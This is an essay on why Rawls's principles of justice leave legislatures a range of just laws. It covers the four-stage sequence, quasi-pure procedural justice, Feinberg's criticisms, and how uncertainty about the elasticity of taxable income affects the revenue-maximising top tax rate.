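# Why Rawls's principles of justice leave legislatures a range of just laws

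## Rawls's two principles and the kinds of procedural justice

Justice as fairness is a theory of what makes the main institutions of a society just. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) presented it in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971, as an alternative to utilitarianism, the doctrine that institutions should produce the greatest total or average well-being. The theory centres on two principles, one for liberties and one for social and economic inequalities. Rawls meant them as a standard by which citizens could judge a constitution, an economy or a statute.

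He also thought that the standard often does not determine a single answer, because on many questions of social and economic policy several laws are compatible with the principles. In those cases, Rawls held, any of these laws is just if a legislature acting under a just constitution has enacted it. This view of justice is unusual, since a person who thinks a tax unjust does not usually change her mind on learning that parliament voted for it.

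### What the principles require

The principles apply to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, meaning the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as markets, property law and the family. He chose it because these institutions affect people's prospects from birth and favour some starting places over others, and nobody can claim to have earned theirs. He did not claim that the same principles suit private associations or relations between states.

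In their final form the two principles come to this:

1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive total system of basic liberties that everyone can have together.
2. Social and economic inequalities must (a) work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, within the limits of what each generation owes in savings to the next, and (b) attach to offices and positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

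Part (a) of the second principle is the difference principle.

Rawls's list of basic liberties includes the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of the person, the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. He left out some familiar freedoms, including the right to own means of production and freedom of contract as defenders of laissez-faire understand it, so the priority of the first principle does not protect them. In a later restatement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he asked for a "fully adequate scheme" of liberties instead of the most extensive one. This loosens the principle a little, since more than one scheme might be adequate.

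Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Removing legal barriers is not enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, if talent and willingness are spread evenly across classes, about a quarter of the people in any broad type of occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families.

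Rawls ranked the principles in what he called lexical order, after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. The first principle comes before the second, and within the second, fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. A society therefore may not restrict basic liberties for economic gain, even in the case Rawls imagined, where people seem willing to give up certain political rights for a large economic return. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ordering also rules out exempting college students from a military draft on the ground that educated civilians raise output. Liberty may be limited only for the sake of liberty, as when freedom of speech threatens someone's right to a fair trial. Rawls made an exception for societies that cannot yet establish the liberties effectively, but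 even there a restriction must help create the conditions for removing it.

The difference principle is easiest to see with numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives lifetime-average incomes for representative members of three groups under four possible economies:

| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
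| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

The just choice is C, because the least advantaged get 30,000 there and less everywhere else. D's three figures add up to 620,000, against 270,000 in C, so if the groups are equal in size, anyone who wanted the largest total income would choose D. The difference principle excludes D because each person in the least advantaged group would get 10,000 less than in C. There is one right answer, and anyone who has the figures can find it without a vote.

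### Primary goods and the least advantaged

Rawls compared people by their shares of primary goods, rather than by income alone or by happiness. These goods are rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. At first he described them as things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants. By the time he wrote a preface in 1990, he defined them instead as what people need as free and equal citizens over a complete life. Under either definition, primary goods are a practical basis for comparison because citizens of different faiths can agree on how much money or authority a person has, but have little hope of agreeing on how well his life is going.

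The difference principle also requires less measurement than utilitarianism. A utilitarian has to add up gains and losses across the whole population. Someone applying the difference principle has to identify the worst-off group and judge whether a policy raises or lowers its position, but doesn't have to measure how far other groups stand above it. Judging the worst-off group's position still requires weighing the primary goods together in an index.

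The least advantaged can be identified only roughly. Rawls described them as people who have bad luck in the family and class they come from, their natural talents, and their fortune in the course of life. For practical use he offered two cut-offs. The first takes a social position, say that of the unskilled worker, and includes everyone with about that income and wealth or less. The second includes everyone with less than half the median. The two can give different results, since an unskilled worker on 60 per cent of the median belongs to the group only under the first. Rawls left the choice open and wrote that "any procedure is bound to be somewhat ad hoc". He also set aside hard questions of health care and disability by assuming that everyone's needs and capacities fall within a normal range.

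### The original position

To justify these principles, Rawls asked what people would choose if they had to settle the basic terms of their society together, once and for all, from a fair starting point. He called this imagined situation the original position. It is fair because a "veil of ignorance" limits what the choosers (the "parties") know. They do not know their class, race, sex, talents, religion, idea of a good life, attitude to risk or generation, or how rich their society is. They do know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology, and they assume that they would rather have more primary goods than fewer.

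Under these conditions nobody can bargain, because no party knows which terms would be better for him. All the parties face the same considerations and reason in the same way, so an argument that convinces one convinces everyone. Rawls therefore says the agreement can be treated as the choice of a single person picked at random.

The parties begin with equal shares, because none of them can reasonably expect more or has a reason to accept less. They then see that some inequalities, such as higher pay for work that takes long training, could leave everybody with more. Only envy would make them refuse, and Rawls assumes that they feel none. But because they start from equality, those who gain least can in effect veto any inequality they do not accept. The liberties rank first because each party may turn out to have commitments, such as religious ones, that he could not put at risk for money.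 Rawls compares the result to the society a person would design if his enemy were going to assign him his place in it, though he adds that the parties do not assume they have such an enemy.

In the 1990 preface, Rawls called the case for the difference principle "less evident" than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity, and doubted that it would ever have the same force.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement, unlike an actual one, binds nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that the agreement is meant to work out what follows from convictions people already have, such as the conviction that being born rich or white gives nobody a claim to better treatment, and not to create obligations. This seems a good answer to Dworkin, but it makes the argument only as strong as those convictions, which some philosophers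 reject. Robert Nozick, for example, held that people have property rights before there is any society to cooperate in. On that view, the original position looks like the wrong place to start.

### Ideal theory

The parties also assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose, which Rawls called strict compliance. This assumption separates ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society under reasonably favourable conditions, from nonideal theory, which deals with injustice and misfortune. Punishment, just war, compensation and civil disobedience all belong to nonideal theory. Rawls granted that these are the urgent questions, but he began with ideal theory because he believed that only it could give a systematic understanding of them.

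Rawls illustrates the difference with an example in which rival religious sects are collecting weapons for a civil war. The government passes a law that lets it convict a person if it finds a gun in his house, even if he did not know about the gun, unless he can show that somebody else put it there. There would be no case for such a law if everyone complied with just rules. But Rawls thought citizens might accept it when armed bands are forming, as a smaller loss of liberty than the bands would cause.

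Rawls gave legislatures leeway within ideal theory, so it does not depend on emergencies like this one. Legislatures have it even when legislators accept the two principles and citizens obey the laws.

### Cakes, trials and bets

In §14 of the book, Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. They differ in whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure, and in whether the procedure is sure to produce a result that meets it.

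Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure guaranteed to produce it. When several people want to share a cake, for example, the fair division is an equal one, regardless of how they decide who cuts it. If one person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, he will cut equal slices, since the others would take any larger ones first. The method works as long as he can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls thought that perfect procedural justice was rare, and perhaps impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

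A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard: the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that it will. Through bad luck, a court may send an innocent man to prison even when everyone has acted properly. The designers of a trial can aim at most for a procedure that gets the right answer most of the time.

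Pure procedural justice has no standard for a fair result apart from the procedure itself. Rawls's example is gambling. Suppose four people start with 100 each and make a series of bets. Every bet has an expected gain of zero, nobody cheats, and everyone plays voluntarily. At the end, one of them may have all 400, or each may have 100 again. Any division of the 400 that the bets produce is fair. The only way to tell who ought to have the money is to look at how the bets went.

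The players must therefore actually make the bets. A player cannot claim the 400 just because he could have won it in fair bets. Rawls pointed out that if this were enough, almost any distribution of goods would count as just, because almost any could have resulted from some series of fair gambles.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, contrasts procedures that are just because of the outcomes they produce, as with the cake and the trial, with pure procedural justice, where the procedure makes the outcome just. The entry's own example of the pure kind is a lottery.

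Rawls relied on pure procedural justice at two important points. The first is the distribution of income. If the basic structure is just and people keep to its rules, the resulting wages and holdings are just, and nobody needs to inspect each transaction. The second is the original position, where Rawls wanted a procedure so fair that any principles the parties agreed to would be just. This use fits the gambling example loosely, since nobody ever carries out the choice in the original position. Perhaps this does no harm. The parties all reason alike and can reach only one result, so one person can work it out for them, whereas bets can end in many ways and must be played to determine the result.

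Rawls wrote that the two principles "define an independent standard of the desired outcome" for laws, and that the political process is at best a case of imperfect procedural justice. Members of a parliament may debate honestly, follow every rule and still pass an unjust tax. Their vote doesn't make the tax just, in the same way that a jury's guilty verdict doesn't make an innocent man a thief. This raises the question of how a legislature's choice can make any difference to what is just.

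## How the four-stage sequence produces a range of just laws

In §31 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explained how to get from two very general principles to a verdict on a particular law. He began with three judgments that a citizen has to make. She must decide whether a law is just. Because other people will disagree with her, especially when their interests are at stake, she must also decide what sort of constitution would settle the disagreement justly. And because even a just constitution can produce an unjust law, she must decide when she should go along with the majority and when she may refuse.

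The two principles are too general to answer these questions directly. The difference principle, for example, does not specify a rate of sales tax. Rawls therefore extended the thought experiment of the original position into a four-stage sequence, in which imagined people choose principles, then a constitution, then laws, and finally apply the laws to cases. Their decisions at each stage bind them at the next. Rawls said that the United States Constitution and its history suggested the idea to him.

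*The four-stage sequence* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) describes the sequence as the procedure that makes Rawls's conception of justice "progressively determinate", because the parties learn more about the society as the sequence proceeds. Throughout, the paper adds, the parties must argue from premises that all citizens of a pluralistic society could reasonably accept. This requirement, which Rawls called public reason, comes from his later work and does not appear in §31.

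Rawls stressed that the sequence is a device for applying the principles, not a description of how conventions and parliaments behave. A parliament can pass just laws without knowing about the sequence, and a citizen can work through it on her own to judge a law her parliament has passed.

### Who decides, and what they know

Once the parties in the original position have chosen the two principles, they become delegates to a constitutional convention.

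The delegates learn the general facts about their society, including its natural resources, level of economic development and political culture. They also learn what beliefs and interests people there are likely to have, and what political tactics those people will find rational. They still do not know who they are. The principles already bind them, so they cannot give up freedom of conscience for a more efficient government.

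Delegates to the constitutional convention must make the political process itself just by building into it the liberties of equal citizenship, such as freedom of thought and equal political rights. Several constitutions might do this equally well, and from among these the delegates must choose the one most likely to lead to just and effective laws. Suppose a one-chamber and a two-chamber parliament would protect the liberties equally, but in this country landowners would control the upper chamber and block every bill that helped tenants. The delegates should then choose the single chamber.

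To choose a constitution, the delegates need some idea of which laws would be just, so Rawls has them move back and forth between the constitutional and legislative stages until they find the best one. He compares their problem to one that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham set himself, of designing rules that would lead people with different interests to serve the general happiness. Rawls's delegates instead want rules that lead to just laws.

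At the legislative stage, the parties judge proposed bills as representative legislators. They now know the full range of general economic and social facts, because they must work out which policies would most improve the long-term prospects of the least advantaged. They remain ignorant of their own circumstances, since a legislator who knew that he owned a vineyard might favor a tax on beer out of self-interest. The laws they pass must satisfy both the principles and the constitution.

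In the last stage, judges and administrators apply the laws to particular cases, and citizens follow them. Everyone now has access to all the facts. A tax court, for example, needs to know what the taxpayer earned, and this knowledge does no harm because the rules are already in place. In *Justice, Fairness and Rationality* (1972), an early review of the book, the philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that very few questions at this stage require more than ordinary rules and the facts of the case. A judge seldom has to go back to the constitution, let alone to the two principles. Rawls did not use this stage to decide when citizens may disobey an unjust law, which he treated as a question for nonideal theory.

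Rawls sorted the relevant facts into three kinds. They become available as follows:

| Kind of fact | Original position | Constitutional convention | Legislature | Application to cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How societies work in general | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| General facts about this society, such as its size, wealth and institutions | Unknown | Known where relevant | Known | Known |
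| Facts about individuals, such as their class, talents and interests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |

At each stage, people have the information they need to apply the principles intelligently, but none that would bias them or set them against one another. They can safely learn facts about their society after the original position because they can no longer use those facts to skew the choice of principles.

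### The division of labour

For Rawls, the first principle is the main standard for the constitutional convention, and the second is the main standard for the legislature. Because the constitution limits what the legislature may do, this arrangement also reflects the priority of liberty over economic gain.

His reason was that some injustices are much easier to see than others. If a law bars a religious minority from voting, anyone can see the injustice by reading the law. But suppose a finance minister cuts a tax on wealth and predicts that the extra investment will raise unskilled workers' wages within ten years. To know whether the cut satisfies the difference principle, a citizen would have to know how investors will respond, what wages would have been without the cut, and whether some other policy would have raised them more. Honest and competent people will disagree about all of this.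 Rawls thought the best anyone can often say of such a policy is that it is "at least not clearly unjust".

Feinberg doubted that the first principle was as clear as this suggests. He imagined one society in which everyone has an absolute right to move his hands as he likes, and another in which everyone has an absolute right not to be punched in the nose. Each society gives all its members the same liberty, and as much of it as they can all have together, so both seem to satisfy the principle. Rawls could say that one of these liberties is more basic than the other, but Feinberg found no test of "basicness" in the book. He thought the problem was especially urgent for lawyers, who must draw the line between free speech and protection from defamation, or between one person's right to know and another's right to privacy.

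The nose example is perhaps not too worrying, because Rawls's list of basic liberties includes freedom of the person, which surely protects people from being hit and does not obviously protect swinging one's arms in a crowd. But a list cannot settle where free speech ends and defamation begins. Rawls accepted that delegates and legislators would often have to balance one liberty against another. He later suggested that they could do this by asking which liberties citizens need to develop and use their sense of justice and to pursue their own idea of a good life. This test would rule out a ban on criticising the government, but it seems unlikely to determine the exact law of libel, so several libel laws may be compatible with the first principle.

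So Rawls's claim holds better for gross violations of liberty, such as taking away a minority's vote, than for the details. This is enough for his division of labour, because a constitution can forbid the gross violations and leave many of the details to later decisions.

### From one test to several laws

Rawls defined just laws as those that legislators would enact at the legislative stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* treats this as a criterion of correctness for actual laws. The imagined legislators have all the relevant true information, respect a just constitution and conscientiously apply the principles. Criticising a law means arguing that these legislators would not have passed it.

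Rawls then conceded that the test is "often indeterminate", because it is not always clear which of several constitutions, or economic and social arrangements, these people would choose. He said that when this happens, justice is indeterminate to the same extent.

When the imagined legislature cannot choose between two laws, Rawls infers that both are just. He can do so because he uses the legislators' choice to define what a just law is. If the definition does not single out one law, he has no further fact about justice to appeal to. The inference would fail if the legislature were just an instrument for detecting which law is just, because its failure to choose could then reflect the limits of the instrument. The inference is safest where the principles themselves leave a choice open. It is weaker where legislators merely lack evidence, since the difference principle may then have an answer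 that nobody has found. Rawls recognised both kinds of case.

Rawls first said that just laws are those that ideal legislators *would* enact. If they might enact either a sales tax or an income tax, it is not true of either tax that they would enact it, so under a strict reading of the definition neither would be just. Rawls avoided this result by saying that all the institutions within the permitted range are "equally just, meaning that they could be chosen", so a law is just if ideal legislators *could* choose it.

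Two laws are therefore "equally just" when both are compatible with all the constraints of the theory, much as two essays can both pass an exam that is graded only pass or fail. The term does not imply that anyone has measured their justice and found it equal. There can still be facts about justice in these cases. For example, it may be a fact that the sales tax and the income tax are both permissible and that a third tax is not.

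The idea is easier to use with some notation. Let F be the set of feasible laws on some question, and let R, the permitted range, be the set of laws in F that meet every constraint:

R = {x in F : x satisfies the first principle, fair equality of opportunity, the difference principle and the constitution}

A law x is just if

1. x is in R, and
2. a legislature authorised by a just constitution has in fact enacted x.

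Suppose a country needs to raise a fixed sum for its schools and five bills are feasible. Two of them are a sales tax with a rebate for people on low incomes and a progressive income tax. A third bill charges every adult the same amount, which violates the difference principle because it leaves unskilled workers much worse off than the sales tax or the income tax would. A fourth raises the money through university fees that talented students from poor families cannot pay, which violates fair equality of opportunity. The fifth taxes the members of one church, which violates the first principle. If ideal legislators could choose either the sales tax or the income tax, then R contains both, and the legislature may enact whichever it prefers.

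R has several members when the available facts do not show which policy is best for the least advantaged, or when the principles do not fully specify what counts as best for them. Otherwise, one would expect R to have only one member, because the difference principle requires the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. In the earlier comparison of four economies, that member was Economy C.

The range also depends on the society. The income tax might work well in a country with good tax records but fail in one where most people are paid in cash and the government cannot find out what they earn. The two countries can accept the same principles and still have different ranges of just laws.

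### Two roles for one legislature

When a legislature votes on the school bills, it has to avoid the three unjust ones and choose one of the two that remain.

Avoiding the unjust bills is, like a criminal trial, a case of imperfect procedural justice. A majority may pass the flat charge, an unjust law, because it has misread the evidence or because its members have high incomes and would save money.

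When the legislature chooses between the sales tax and the income tax, its vote determines which one is just. Rawls called this quasi-pure procedural justice. As in gambling, the procedure helps determine which result is just, but here it does so only within limits that the procedure did not create.

The gambling example can show how this works if we add a rule that nobody may leave with less than 50. The four players started with 100 each, so one player can leave with at most 250 of the 400. A division that leaves somebody with 30 breaks the rule, even if the bets were honest. Many divisions follow the rule, and only the bets can make one of them the right one. A casino could enforce the rule by stopping the game in time, but nobody can reliably stop a legislature from going outside R.

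The second condition is that the legislature actually enacts the law. If a president ignores parliament and imposes the income tax by decree, the tax fails this condition, even though parliament could have passed the same tax. Rawls wrote only that laws are just "provided that" they meet both conditions, which leaves open whether a law could be just in some other way. But he also held that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if people carry it out, which suggests he thought enactment was necessary in these cases.

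Rawls had another reason for the word "quasi". In §54 he said that a vote within the range does not literally define the right result, whereas the bets do. A member who voted for the sales tax does not have to believe that the income tax is the better policy, but she cannot show, from principles that her fellow citizens share, that the majority chose wrongly.

Feinberg thought that Rawls trusted procedures too much in economic matters. Rawls had said that nobody can judge a distribution of income apart from the system that produced it. Feinberg replied that we are sometimes more confident that a result is unjust than that the system is fair, even when we are quite confident in the system. For example, a pension law might be well within the permitted range and still leave a widow without money because she posted a form one day late. Feinberg advised leaving the system alone in such cases and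 correcting the result. He saw this as the purpose of ombudsmen and of courts of equity, which can depart from a rule when it works unfairly. He seems to be right. Rawls's view needs little change to accommodate this, since a legislature can write such corrections into the law, but it means that a just law can have some unjust results.

### Choosing among equally just laws

The legislature still needs some way to decide between the sales tax and the income tax. Feinberg took Rawls to hold that considerations other than justice become relevant when the options are equally just. Feinberg's own examples included general health and happiness, perfection of character, social progress and economic growth. So the legislature may choose the sales tax because it expects faster growth, but it may not choose the flat charge for that reason, even if the flat charge would produce the fastest growth.

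Rawls said little about how legislators should choose between equally just laws. His ideal legislators vote only on their judgment of which law best fits the principles of justice, so a legislator who thinks two bills fit equally well has no basis for choosing between them. Rawls said only that the actual course of discussion would have to select a policy. In later work he accepted that many legislative questions can be settled only by a vote, and that nonpolitical values may properly influence how people vote. This later view is close to Feinberg's reading.

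Feinberg distinguished between what is just and what is right all things considered, and thought that a large enough gain in welfare might sometimes outweigh a small injustice. If so, a legislature could sometimes be right to pass a law outside R. He imagined an innovation that makes people who are already well off much richer but costs each member of the poorer classes a penny a year. If there are ten million poor people, together they lose 100,000 a year, while the rich might gain a billion. The difference principle forbids this, and Feinberg thought it "far from intuitively obvious" that the principle was right.

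Rawls had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that the difference principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities, because equal liberties and open positions would prevent them from arising. In the notation above, the law that costs the poor a penny is not in F. Feinberg pointed out that Rawls had not accepted a similar reply from utilitarians. When they said that restricting liberty would never in fact maximise welfare, Rawls answered that the parties might as well guarantee liberty directly and not rely on the welfare calculation.

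Feinberg's complaint about consistency is fair, but Rawls suggested a better reply to the example elsewhere, when he wrote that large gains to the better off will surely leave some way to help the worse off too. The government could tax the billion and give every poor person the penny back, or much more. If that policy is feasible, the original proposal is unjust because a better one is available, and that conclusion no longer seems so strange. Feinberg's objection holds only where the rich can gain and nobody can find a way to share the gain.

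### Whether the indeterminacy is a defect

Rawls said that the indeterminacy of his theory is "not in itself a defect" and is what we should expect. He thought the theory would be worthwhile if its range of just laws fits our considered judgments better than the ranges of existing theories do, and if it identifies the graver wrongs more sharply.

This is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't excuse every degree of indeterminacy. A theory on which every feasible law was just would be useless. So would the principle that laws must serve the common good, since the supporters of all five school bills would claim that theirs did. To be informative, a theory has to exclude some laws that legislatures are tempted to pass, and for reasons that even the people who want those laws can check. Otherwise, citizens who disagreed about a law would also disagree about whether it was in the range.

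The first principle does well by this test. A majority might be very tempted to tax an unpopular church, but the principle forbids it no matter how much money the tax would raise. The difference principle also excludes a lot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought that it ruled out laissez-faire capitalism, communist command economies and even the modern capitalist welfare state. But he also regarded the choice of economic system as an empirical question, so people who disagree with his economics will draw the range differently, and it is often hard to check whether the difference principle excludes a particular option.

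Rawls thought that utilitarianism only appears to be more precise than his own principles. It is meant to give a single best answer to every question, but that answer depends on comparing how much different people gain in well-being. Two utilitarians could agree on every figure in a budget and still disagree about how much an extra 100 would add to the well-being of a pensioner and of a surgeon.

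A more awkward comparison is with intuitionism, the view that there are several basic moral principles and no general rule for ranking them. Rawls objected that an intuitionist who cannot say how much weight each principle has is left with only "half a conception" of justice. Feinberg, who counted himself an intuitionist, replied that reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't produce agreement. A film critic can give good reasons why acting and photography matter to a film's quality and length does not. He may have no formula for deciding whether a well-acted poor story is better than a poorly acted good one, but it doesn't follow that film criticism is all a matter of taste.

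If Rawls may say that we should expect a range of answers, it is hard to see why Feinberg may not say the same. They differ in how much they leave open. Under Rawls's ranking of the principles, no amount of revenue can justify the church tax, whereas Feinberg would want to know how much good the money would do. On the sales tax and the income tax, Rawls's legislators are in much the same position as the film critic.

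## Uncertain evidence and the difference principle

Whether a tax satisfies the difference principle often depends on what Rawls called "speculative political and economic doctrines". This is evidential indeterminacy, in which there is a right answer but the available facts do not show what it is. For example, economists have a simple formula for the best top rate of income tax but still disagree widely about what that rate is.

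### The best top rate

Suppose a country taxes all income above some threshold at a single top rate and gives the revenue to its least advantaged citizens. Suppose also that the top rate affects them in no other way. The difference principle then requires the rate that raises the most money. That rate will be below 100 per cent, since people who kept none of their extra income would stop earning it or stop reporting it.

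How far below depends on the elasticity of taxable income, e, which is the percentage by which reported income falls when the share people keep of an extra dollar falls by 1 per cent.

In 2007, the top 1 per cent of American taxpayers had incomes above roughly 400,000 dollars, and averaged about 1.2 million. Suppose the top rate is 50 per cent and e is 0.25. If the government raises the rate by one percentage point, it collects an extra 8,000 dollars from the average top earner if his reported income stays the same. But he now keeps 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2 per cent less, so his reported income falls by 0.5 per cent, or 6,000 dollars. That costs the government about 3,000 dollars in tax. It still gains about 5,000 dollars overall, so it should raise the rate further. At higher rates the loss is bigger, because each cent is a larger part of what he keeps. Near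 73 per cent, the gain and the loss are both about 8,000 dollars, and revenue is at its peak.

In general, let t be the top rate, k the threshold and z the average income of the people above it. The gain equals the loss when z − k = t·e·z/(1 − t), and solving for t gives

t = 1/(1 + a·e), where a = z/(z − k).

The number a measures how concentrated top incomes are. It is lower when more of the top earners' income lies far above the threshold, and a lower a raises the best rate. Here a is 1.2 million divided by 0.8 million, or 1.5.

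The formula comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Emmanuel Saez, who noted that Roberts had reached similar results by a similar method. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, give a short proof. With a = 1.5, the best rate varies with e as follows:

| e | Fall in reported income when people keep 10 per cent less of each extra dollar | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
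| 0.1 | 1 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 0.25 | 2.5 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 0.5 | 5 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |

The formula gives no weight to extra income at the top. This suits the difference principle, under which gains to the rich count only if they help the worst off. A utilitarian would give such income some weight, but this barely changes the best tax rate. If she counts an extra dollar at the top as worth 4 cents of public revenue, and e is 0.25, her best rate is 72 per cent instead of 73. People with quite different principles can therefore agree on the rate if they agree on e.

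### What economists know about a and e

Economists can estimate *a* from tax returns, and there is little dispute about its value. In US data for 2005 it was close to 1.5 at any threshold above about 300,000 dollars, and figures for 2021 imply a value between 1.5 and 1.6.

The elasticity is much harder to measure. Under a progressive tax, a pay rise can push someone into a higher bracket, so high incomes and high rates go together even if taxes discourage work. Researchers avoid this problem by studying changes in tax law. But if top incomes are already growing faster than others when a government cuts the top rate, some of that growth will look like a response to the cut. People who have had an unusually good year also tend to earn less the next year, whatever happens to their taxes.

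Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, collected 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. The mean was 0.287 for income before tax deductions and 0.403 for income after them. With a = 1.5, these give best rates of 70 and 62 per cent. The average after deductions varied more widely with the researchers' methods, from 0.074 to 0.827, which gives best rates from 90 per cent down to 45. Neisser also found signs of selective reporting. Statistically significant results appeared too often, and estimates bunched between 0 and 0.4 and just below 1, where they fit theory and earlier findings. The published average may therefore not be a good guide.

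Rawls's interest in long-term prospects adds another difficulty, because most tax studies follow people for only a few years. In *Micro versus Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2025) used Danish administrative records to study people who changed jobs. They reasoned that extra effort often raises earnings later, when it leads to a better job, so a tax change may take years to show its full effect. They estimated an elasticity of roughly 0.2 in the short run and around 0.5 in the long run. If those figures held for top earners, the best tax rate for them would be 77 per cent based on the short-run figure and 57 per cent based on the long-run figure, which is the one Rawls would need. It is not clear that the figures hold for other groups, such as American executives.

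### What the formula omits

Part of e reflects tax avoidance. Suppose e is 0.5, with 0.2 because top earners work less and 0.3 because they take more of their pay as untaxed perks. If parliament leaves the perks alone, the best rate is 57 per cent. If it taxes them like ordinary income, earners have no reason to shift their pay, so e falls to 0.2 and the best rate rises to 77 per cent. Piketty and colleagues conclude that governments should close such loopholes before considering high rates, though they accept that governments cannot close them all, since stopping offshore evasion, for example, requires international cooperation. A legislature therefore cannot treat e as a fixed fact about its citizens, because e depends partly on the rest of the tax code.

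The formula also assumes that the top rate does not affect other people's wages. An executive who keeps 60 cents of an extra dollar has more reason to press the board for a rise than one who keeps 20. If the rise comes at the expense of other employees, a higher tax protects them by reducing the executive's reason to bargain. Piketty and colleagues adjust the formula for this. With e still at 0.5, but 0.3 of it now due to bargaining, the best rate rises from 57 to 83 per cent. However, if top earners are paid less than they produce, other people lose when top earners work less, and the best rate may be lower than the original formula gives.

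Their evidence for bargaining is suggestive. In 18 rich countries since 1960, the share of income going to the top 1 per cent rose most where top tax rates fell most, but the countries with the largest cuts did not grow noticeably faster. American chief executives also received more pay for industry-wide good luck when top rates were low. These are correlations, and governments that cut top rates often changed other things, such as financial regulation and union law. The 0.3 is their preferred reading of the data, not a direct measurement.

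Growth could matter much more. Jones (2022), in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas*, models entrepreneurs who work for the chance of a very high income and whose ideas raise everyone's income. In his baseline case, the revenue-maximising top tax rate is 91 per cent if he ignores innovation, but the rate that is best for workers is 9 per cent once he includes it. Other plausible assumptions give rates from 50 per cent to −26 per cent (a subsidy). Jones wants to show that the effect on ideas may be too large to ignore. He says none of these figures is an estimate of the right rate, because his model leaves out a good deal.

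His simplest example compares top tax rates of 50 and 75 per cent. The higher rate raises additional revenue of about 2.5 per cent of national income before anyone changes their behaviour, but in the long run it makes income per person about 7 per cent lower. If the government gives the revenue to the poorer half of the population, they gain 5 per cent from the transfer but lose 7 per cent from the fall in income.

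This would be a good argument against the higher rate if the difference principle were about the poorer half, but Rawls's least advantaged may be a much smaller group. If the same money went to the poorest tenth, each would receive about 25 per cent of average income, far more than a 7 per cent fall would cost them. The actual gain would be smaller, because the tax would raise less once people responded to it, but the example no longer clearly favours the lower rate.

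Researchers also disagree about how much inventors respond to taxes. Jones reports research in which inventors who kept 10 per cent more of their income produced 6 to 9 per cent more patents. But he also describes work that compares a career in invention to a lottery ticket. On that view, taxing the largest rewards has little effect on who becomes an inventor. He suggests that high taxes might even help if they lead talented people to start companies instead of managing hedge funds.

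Migration pushes the best rate down, since a country that loses a top earner loses all the tax she would have paid. Jones cites studies in which superstar inventors, especially those working outside their home countries, and star scientists in the United States moved readily in response to taxes. But much of this movement is between places with different rates, so people would have less reason to leave if neighbouring countries raised their taxes together. The best rate for one parliament therefore depends partly on the rates other parliaments set.

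### Rawls on taxation

Rawls did not propose a top rate of income tax. In §43 he divided the economic work of government into "branches". The transfer branch guarantees a minimum income, for example through family allowances or a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings. In §44 he said the government should raise this minimum, along with the taxes that pay for it, until either the society can no longer save what it owes to later generations or the taxes damage the economy so much that the prospects of the worst off start to fall. The second limit is close to the reasoning behind the formula, except that Rawls had in mind a tax with one rate for everyone.

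The distribution branch levies taxes for two purposes. One is to break up large concentrations of wealth, which threaten fair equality of opportunity and what Rawls called the fair value of political liberty, roughly an equal chance for rich and poor to influence politics. Inheritance and gift taxes serve this purpose and are not meant to raise revenue. Rawls thought that deciding how much concentration is too much would take "theory, good sense, and plain hunch".

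Rawls suggested that a flat tax on spending, with exemptions for dependants, might be part of the best scheme for raising revenue. Such a tax charges people for what they take out of the common store instead of what they put in, and it may interfere less with incentives. He would have kept progressive rates only where they were needed to protect the basic liberties and fair opportunity. These proposals were for an ideal society. He said that even steeply progressive income taxes may be justified where existing institutions are unjust.

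Rawls's ranking of the principles could also justify a top rate higher than the formula gives. Suppose e is 0.25 and the formula gives 73 per cent, but at that rate a few hundred families can still afford to buy elections. A rate of 90 per cent would leave less money for the poor, but a legislature could defend it as protecting political liberty, which Rawls ranks first. The legislature would then need evidence about how income turns into political influence, as well as about e.

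Rawls called the choice between flat and progressive taxes a matter of "political judgment and not part of a theory of justice". He was right that a philosopher cannot work out e, but the theory may still have an answer. Similarly, a building code that requires a bridge to carry 40 tonnes does not include the engineering calculations, but a particular bridge either meets the code or fails it.

### Whether uncertainty makes several rates just

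Suppose a legislature knows only that e is somewhere between 0.1 and 1. Each figure below is the revenue from a top rate as a percentage of the most that any rate could raise, assuming that a is 1.5 and that e is the same at every tax rate:

| Top rate | If e is 0.1 | If e is 0.25 | If e is 0.5 | If e is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 per cent | 100 | 91 | 62 | 22 |
| 73 per cent | 93 | 100 | 91 | 56 |
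| 57 per cent | 79 | 93 | 100 | 86 |
| 40 per cent | 58 | 74 | 90 | 100 |

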